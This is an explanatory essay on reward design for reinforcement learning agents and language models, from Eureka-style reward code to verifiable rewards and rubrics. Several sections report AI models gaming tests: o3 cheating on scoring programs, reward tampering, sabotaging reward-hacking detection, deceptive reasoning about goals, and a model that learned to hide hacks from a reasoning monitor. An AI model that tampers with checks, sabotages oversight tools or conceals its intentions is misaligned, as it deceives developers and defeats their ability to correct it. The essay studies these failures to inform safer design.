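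Each of these signals is a crude goal by itself, so they propose that a neural network select and combine them to suit the user. A user who asks to get fitter might get a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The agent optimises this reward, and the network adjusts the combination to increase the satisfaction that the user reports.

Suppose the reward starts as one point per thousand steps and one point per hour of sleep. A gentle plan with 10,000 steps and 7 hours of sleep scores 17, and a punishing one with 16,000 steps and 4 hours scores 20, so the agent recommends the second. The user complains of exhaustion, and the network raises the weight on sleep to 3. The gentle plan now scores 31 and the punishing one 28. The reward is still a weighted sum, like those designers write by hand, but the network now adjusts the weights. Silver and Sutton expect such adjustments to correct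 many bad rewards in time, though they say nothing guarantees perfect alignment. For instance, they expect that an agent told to make paperclips would get a new reward when people showed concern, long before it used up the Earth's resources.

Byrnes, who argued that most reward functions would teach an agent merely to avoid getting caught, replied in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). Byrnes takes the proposal to mean that the network picks one reward from a large family, and objects that a clever way of choosing doesn't help because every reward in this "100-dimensional snake pit" is dangerous. For example, if a wearable tracker counts steps, a capable agent can strap it to a paint shaker. The shaker would log 100,000 steps a day, so it would earn more than walking whatever positive weight the reward gives to steps. The agent could also force the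 user to exercise, or drug them to make them sleep longer. If the reward includes the user's satisfaction, the agent could pressure the user into reporting more of it.

But a user who finds the tracker on a paint shaker will complain, and the reward will change. Byrnes accepts that this cycle of training, noticing and correcting works well today and will for a while, but thinks it will stop working once an agent can foresee the correction and plan around it, for example by hiding what it is doing. So the dispute is mostly about whether agents much more capable than current ones would let people change their rewards. Silver and Sutton's sketch neither includes nor rules out the remedy from the work on reward tampering, which is an agent that plans as if no correction were coming. Byrnes also gives examples, but no proof, for the claim that every reward in the family is bad.

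In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes expects such failures to come "roaring back" in future systems because programmers write reward functions in code, not in natural language. This argument applies less directly to a network that takes the user's words as input. Byrnes answers that somebody still has to specify what data the network learns from and what counts as success, and that an agent can exploit those choices too.

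Byrnes thinks a safe reward function probably exists, but that nobody has one yet. One partial remedy would be to reward only progress over the next hour, which would give the agent little reason to gather power or deceive its user for a distant reward. But this would also sacrifice the patient planning over months and years that Silver and Sutton want from such agents.

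## Reward code written by language models and for them

Silver and Sutton propose using a neural network to combine measured signals into a reward. More commonly, a language model writes the reward as ordinary code. People can read and edit this code, and a simulator can run it for thousands of robots at once, which would take a lot of computation with a large reward model. Companies that train language models have also returned to written rules for part of that training, because a program can check many answers in mathematics and programming.

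### The Eureka loop

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) used the language model GPT-4 to design rewards for simulated robots. GPT-4 received a task description and the simulator's source code, which lists the quantities a reward can use, such as the position of each fingertip. It then wrote 16 candidate reward functions in Python. The system trained an agent on each one and scored the agents with the benchmark's "fitness function". On the 20 tasks for a pair of robot hands, this score was 1 for success and 0 for failure.

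GPT-4 then received the best candidate, its score and a summary of how each reward term had changed during training, and it wrote 16 revised versions. If one term had stayed near zero, for example, GPT-4 could rescale it. After five rounds, the system returned the best of the 80 candidates. On the nine tasks with other robots, leaving out the summary lowered the average score by 28.6%.

One of the paper's examples rewards a robot hand for turning an object to a target orientation. The first draft added the distance between the object and the nearest fingertip to the reward, so the hand could earn more by keeping its fingers away. A revision replaced this distance, d, with e^(−10d), which is 1 when a fingertip is at the object and shrinks as it moves away. The final version was

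R = 0.5 × rotation + 0.3 × closeness − 0.2 × spin penalty.

The spin penalty is 0 up to a speed of 0.5. At a higher speed v it is proportional to e^(−5(v − 0.5)), so it shrinks as the speed rises. Spinning the object at 0.6 reduces the agent's reward by about 0.12 per step, while spinning it at 1.5 reduces it by only about 0.001. Someone who read only the name of the term would expect the penalty to grow with speed. Nothing in the loop required correcting this as long as the agents scored well, and a penalty that almost vanishes at high speed may even suit a task that requires quick turns.

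Eureka's rewards did at least as well as the benchmarks' human-written ones on 24 of 29 tasks, or 83%. This is more impressive because the training settings had been tuned for the human rewards, but Eureka also chose its rewards using the same score that decided the comparison. Most of its rewards correlated weakly with the human ones. When Ma and colleagues gave Eureka a human reward to start from, the result beat both that reward and the one Eureka wrote from scratch. They suggest that designers generally know which quantities matter but are worse at combining them into a reward. Similarly, the participants in Booth and colleagues' study understood hunger and thirst but chose reward values whose totals favored the wrong behavior.

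A language model's first attempt at reward code can make an agent perform worse than it would with no added rewards. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* tested this on grid puzzles where the agent gets a reward only at the end. In a small puzzle with a key and a door, agents succeeded 99.8% of the time without added rewards and 85.3% of the time with rewards that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote in one attempt. On a map with lava, success fell from 64.4% to 38.2%. Often the added rewards totaled more than the reward for reaching the goal, as with the robot that kept touching the ball, or the code misinterpreted the simulator's data.

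Up to three rounds of revision helped a lot in some puzzles. In a larger version of the key puzzle, agents succeeded 2.3% of the time without added rewards and 97.6% with revised ones. But much of the gain came from listing typical mistakes in the prompt. When the prompt for the first attempt also included that list, revision had no statistically reliable advantage in any of six comparisons across three language models and two puzzles. Generating several candidates and choosing among them, with the same number of calls to the model, was also competitive with revision.

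### Who supplies the goal

Eureka solves the reward design problem, which takes the measure of success as given. The people who built the benchmark had written that measure before GPT-4 wrote the reward. *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (Qian, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) notes that in this kind of research generally, a human or some other authority serves as the fitness function by evaluating the policy.

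The difference is visible when the instructions ask for more than the success measure checks. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) asked for a humanoid robot that walks to a package, stands behind it, keeps contact and gently pushes it to a target. With Eureka's reward, the robot threw the package. The benchmark counted this as a success because it checks only whether the package ends close enough to the target. The language model had received the full instruction, but the loop selected rewards by success rate, so the word "gently" did not affect which reward was selected.

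Ma and colleagues also tried replacing the score with a person's comments. The person watched a simulated humanoid run and described what should change, and GPT-4 revised the reward accordingly. A large majority of 20 people preferred the resulting gait to that of the best agent from the automatic loop. The preferred gait was slightly slower but looked safer and more stable, qualities the fitness function didn't measure.

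Some instructions also need a reward with more inputs. Suppose a household robot should hurry down a hall to fetch a mop but walk slowly down it to greet a guest. If the state records only the robot's position and speed, no single reward for walking in the hall fits both cases. Qian and colleagues split the reward into one part for how the robot carries out its current subtask and another for which subtask it chooses next, given the previous one. They prove that this can express more than a reward based only on states and actions. As with the reward machines described earlier, this works because the reward can depend on what the robot is in the middle of doing. The designer still supplies the reward for completing the task, and a language model adds terms for how the robot should do it.

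### The BIRD benchmark

Many later methods changed parts of Eureka's loop, but their papers used different language models, tasks and training budgets. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) introduces BIRD, a benchmark for comparing these methods under the same conditions, and tests six of them on 21 simulated tasks, which include opening drawers, brushing a patient's teeth, and walking or crawling as a humanoid. Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards. Five of the methods tried eight candidate rewards in each of five rounds, so each search trained 40 agents.

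The strongest method overall was REvolve, which keeps several groups of candidates and combines them instead of revising only the current best. No other method consistently beat the rest. The researchers then tested 30 individual design choices on nine tasks, and only four clearly helped:

- keeping the agent from the point in training when it earned the most from its own reward, instead of the final one
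- giving the language model a summary of the feedback
- scoring candidates by task success
- showing the model the last four turns of the conversation

Providing tips on reward design or the simulator's source code had no clear benefit.

The researchers tried 24 variants of an existing method and produced two new methods, ERA-S and ERA-U, that ranked first and second overall. The two differ only in how they rank candidates. ERA-S uses the benchmark's own measure, while ERA-U uses a model that looks at images of the agent and rates how well it completed the task. ERA-U came second without access to the benchmark's score.

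Revision generally didn't make the rewards more like the benchmark's own. The researchers measured the distance between rewards with a metric that ignores potential-based shaping, and on the ten robot-arm tasks this distance rose slightly over five rounds. The distance also had almost no correlation with the agents' scores. This fits Singh and colleagues' definition of the best reward, under which the reward doesn't have to resemble the measure of success.

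Two of the researchers also rated 257 video clips for whether the agent completed the task and whether it moved naturally, without knowing which method had produced each clip. Of the 67 humanoid policies in the clips, nine earned more than 75% of the "reference reward", a handcrafted reward that comes with the benchmark, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Two policies that were scripted rather than trained, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place, earned about as much, so the problem lay in the reference reward as well as in the odd habits of trained agents.

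The study shows that a high score did not guarantee natural walking or crawling. It doesn't show that pursuing the score made the movements less natural, because 70 of the 73 naturalness ratings for humanoids were the lowest possible, and nine policies picked at random would probably all have been unnatural too. Few people would accept rocking in place as a way to walk, but finer distinctions would be hard to trust because there were only two raters, both involved in the research.

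A robot that scratched a patient's itch had a more serious fault. It scored well on the handcrafted reference reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons of force, about the weight of 300 kilograms. It scored poorly on a separate handcrafted reward in the same simulator, which was meant to represent the patient's preferences. The search had used the wrong one of these two rewards, and a better language model would have been given the same target.

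### Why written rules returned for language models

A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then train it further, often with reinforcement learning, where the model is the policy and an action is the next piece of text. For years the reward usually came from a reward model trained on human comparisons. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a model called R1-Zero whose rewards came entirely from written rules.

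R1-Zero's reward was the sum of an accuracy reward and a format reward, weighted equally. The accuracy reward depended on whether the final answer was right. For a mathematics problem, the model had to give its answer in a set form, such as inside a box, so that a program could compare it with the known solution. For a programming problem, software ran the model's code on prepared test cases. The format reward was for placing the reasoning between two markers, separate from the answer. Rewards that a program computes by checking an output are called verifiable rewards.

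The researchers avoided a learned reward model for these tasks because they had observed that such models are susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale training. Retraining the reward model would also have taken a lot of computing and complicated the process. A rule that only checks whether the final number matches the solution isn't susceptible in this way, however strange the reasoning is. The rules also didn't prescribe a method, as Sutton and Barto recommend, and nobody had to write out example solutions. During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

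For each question, the model wrote 16 attempts, and the algorithm compared each attempt's reward r with the rest of the group:

A = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

A positive A makes an attempt more likely, and a negative A makes it less likely. Suppose each part of the reward is worth 1 point, all 16 attempts use the right format and four have the right answer. Four attempts then get a reward of 2 and the other twelve get 1. The average is 1.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the correct attempts get an A of about 1.73 and the others about −0.58. The format reward has no effect here because every attempt earned it. If all 16 answers are wrong, every attempt gets an A of 0 and the model learns nothing from the question. This is another case of sparse rewards, so the designer needs questions that the model can sometimes solve.

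Neither rule covered readability. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, so for its successor, R1, the researchers added a third rule that rewarded the share of words in the intended language. This slightly lowered the model's performance, but they kept the rule because people prefer readable text. Gran Turismo Sophy's designers did much the same with collisions, adding a term for something they had omitted and accepting the drawback.

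The rules also couldn't measure whether a letter was helpful or a reply was safe, so DeepSeek trained R1 with learned reward models for such requests. To train the helpfulness model, DeepSeek had an earlier language model compare pairs of answers, and kept 66,000 pairs with a clear preference. It used the helpfulness and safety rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the final stage of training, because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking.

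### What passing the tests leaves out

A model can reach a correct mathematics answer through faulty reasoning, but the answer it is rewarded for is still correct. With code, the reward depends on a few examples of what the program should do. Suppose a model has to write a function that splits a restaurant bill, in cents, into whole-cent shares that differ by at most one cent and add up to the total. The tests use only totals that divide evenly: 1,000 cents among four people, 900 among three and 500 among five.

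| Program | Passes the three tests? | 1,000 cents among three |
|---|---|---|
| Divides evenly and hands out the leftover cents | Yes | 334, 333, 333 |
| Divides and rounds down | Yes | 333, 333, 333 |
| Looks up the three expected answers in a list | Yes | No answer |

The second program loses a cent and the third doesn't split bills at all, but all three earn the full reward. Suppose that of the model's 16 attempts, 2 are like the first program, 5 are like the second, 1 is like the third, and 8 fail. Leaving out the format reward, DeepSeek's formula gives every passing attempt an A of 1 and every failing one an A of −1. Five attempts push the model towards rounding down and only two towards the correct method, because the wrong program was easier to come up with.

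Adding a test with 1,000 cents and three people would fix this case. Only the two correct attempts would pass, and their A would rise to about 2.65. But if the model can see the tests, it can add the new answer to its list. Hidden tests, or tests with random amounts, would make the list useless. These tests still wouldn't check whether other programmers can read the code, whether the code stores the diners' names somewhere it shouldn't, or what it does with a bill for zero people. A designer has to think of each requirement and find a way to check it.

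The model may also be able to change the tests, or make the testing program report success without running them. This is called reward tampering, and unlike the wrong program for splitting bills, it works for any task. The risk is greatest with hard problems, where honest attempts usually fail. If one attempt out of 16 passes by interfering with the tests and the other 15 fail without cheating, the average reward is 0.0625, the standard deviation is about 0.24, and the cheating attempt gets an A of about 3.87, the largest value possible in a group of 16. The formula reinforces rare successes most strongly, which is useful when the model has found a real solution but harmful when it has found an exploit.

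### Exploited tests and wider misbehaviour

Language models have found such exploits in practice. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 cheated in 39 of 128 attempts at a set of research engineering tasks, or about 30%. On a larger set of mostly software tasks, it cheated in 8 of 1,087 attempts, or under 1%. METR suggested that the rates differed partly because the model could see the whole scoring program in the first set. An average rate of cheating is therefore hard to interpret without a description of what the model could see and change.

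*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) made cheating easier to count by changing the tests in programming tasks so that they contradicted the written instructions. A model that follows the instructions must fail, so any pass means that the model followed the tests instead. On one set of tasks based on real software projects, GPT-5 passed 76% of the time. Some of these passes may not be attempts to cheat, since a programmer who finds a conflict between instructions and tests might reasonably guess that the tests are right. Hiding the tests from the models brought the pass rate close to zero.

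These two studies measured how finished models behave. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025) investigated how training on faulty tests affects a model. The researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it with reinforcement learning on real coding tasks that they knew to be exploitable. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point it began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When asked to help write software for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. When asked about its goals, it reasoned deceptively in about half of its responses.

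After ordinary safety training with chat-style questions, the model behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved in some tasks where it acted as an agent. Telling the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable was simpler and worked better. The model still cheated nearly all the time, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%.

The tests and the exploits were the same with and without this instruction, so a designer reading only the reward function would expect the same result. As in CoinRun, the rewards were consistent with more than one lesson. A model that cheats against its instructions can learn something like "I break rules when that earns reward", while one that has permission may learn only how to pass these tests. The researchers made cheating more likely than usual by supplying documents about it and choosing vulnerable tasks, so the percentages aren't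 estimates for ordinary models. The result still gives developers a reason to fix faulty tests, even where the cheating itself does no harm.

### A penalty on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a model that plans to exploit a test often mentions it there. Developers can read the reasoning to catch cheating, and may be tempted to penalise what they find. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

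During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of reward hacking in its solutions became 26% more frequent. A developer who only counted those terms would have concluded that the problem was shrinking. The share of cases in which the model said nothing about the hack rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs in the solutions are proportional to the true number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46.

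In a comparable run where the reward process could no longer see the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the start. This suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions, although the evidence comes from a small run that wasn't part of any released model. The result also fits an earlier experiment at OpenAI, in which Baker and colleagues (2025) deliberately penalised a model for thinking about cheating. The model learned to hide its intentions and continued to cheat. As in Byrnes's argument about lying, a model can avoid the penalty either by not hacking or by not mentioning the hack. Google cites its accident to explain why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

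### Rubrics

Verifiable rewards work only where a program can check the result. For other tasks, designers can write a rubric, a list of criteria with points, and have a language model judge how far a response meets each one. The reward is still a weighted sum of features, but each feature is a model's judgement instead of a measurement. For a question about chest pain, a rubric might give 5 points for advising urgent care, 3 for asking how long the pain has lasted and −4 for stating a diagnosis as certain. The criteria and weights are handcrafted, so people can inspect them, but the judge is a trained neural network and can make unforeseen mistakes.

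The weights can go wrong in the same ways as those in earlier handcrafted rewards. An answer that names a diagnosis with false certainty but meets the other two criteria gets 4 points. A careful answer that asks how long the pain has lasted but doesn't recommend urgent care gets 3. Which answer should score higher is a medical question, and the designer may not have realised that choosing the weights decides it.

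Gunjal and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a language model with such lists. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, it scored up to about 30% higher than a model trained with a judge that gave each answer a single overall grade. However, HealthBench also uses a model to score answers against rubrics, so the test favours answers that this kind of judge rates highly.

Lee and colleagues applied a similar idea to the robot that threw the package. In their system, RDA, a model splits the instruction into subtasks, looks at the trained robot and gives each subtask a score between 0 and 1 with a reason. RDA uses the average score to choose which reward code to keep, and the reasons to guide the next revision. Suppose a robot walks to the package, stands behind it and throws it at the target. If the last of four subtasks is "the package reaches the target", the robot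 might score 1, 1, 0.2 for keeping contact and 1, for an average of 0.8. If the last subtask is instead "push the package to the target", a strict judge would give it 0, and the average would drop to 0.55. RDA lets the model reword vague subtasks between rounds, which can correct wording that a throw would satisfy.

On four humanoid tasks, RDA's robots succeeded about as often as Eureka's, and another language model, also judging from videos, rated them better at following the instructions. If both models miss the same faults, the search can select for those faults without lowering the final rating. People who rated clips for BIRD found that no tested method, including RDA, was consistently both successful and natural on the humanoid and patient-care tasks, though BIRD used different humanoid tasks.

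Part of the difficulty is that videos can leave out information the judge needs. The BIRD raters' judgements of whether the agent had finished the task had a correlation of 0.78 with the benchmark's measurements on robot-arm tasks, but only 0.36 on patient care and 0.26 on the humanoid. A video doesn't show how hard a robot is pressing on someone's arm, so a judge that needs to know this has to get it from the simulator. In some clips the camera angle hid the outcome completely. The model judge scored them anyway, and the researchers noticed the problem only when people watched the clips.

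The model judge also seemed to be least accurate on good agents. Human ratings differed from the benchmark's score by about 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, whether the agent was good or bad. The judge did as well as people on poor agents, but its error rose to about 0.42 on the best ones. The study was small, but if the pattern is real, a search guided by such a judge would get less reliable feedback as its agents improved, and would eventually choose between them almost at random.
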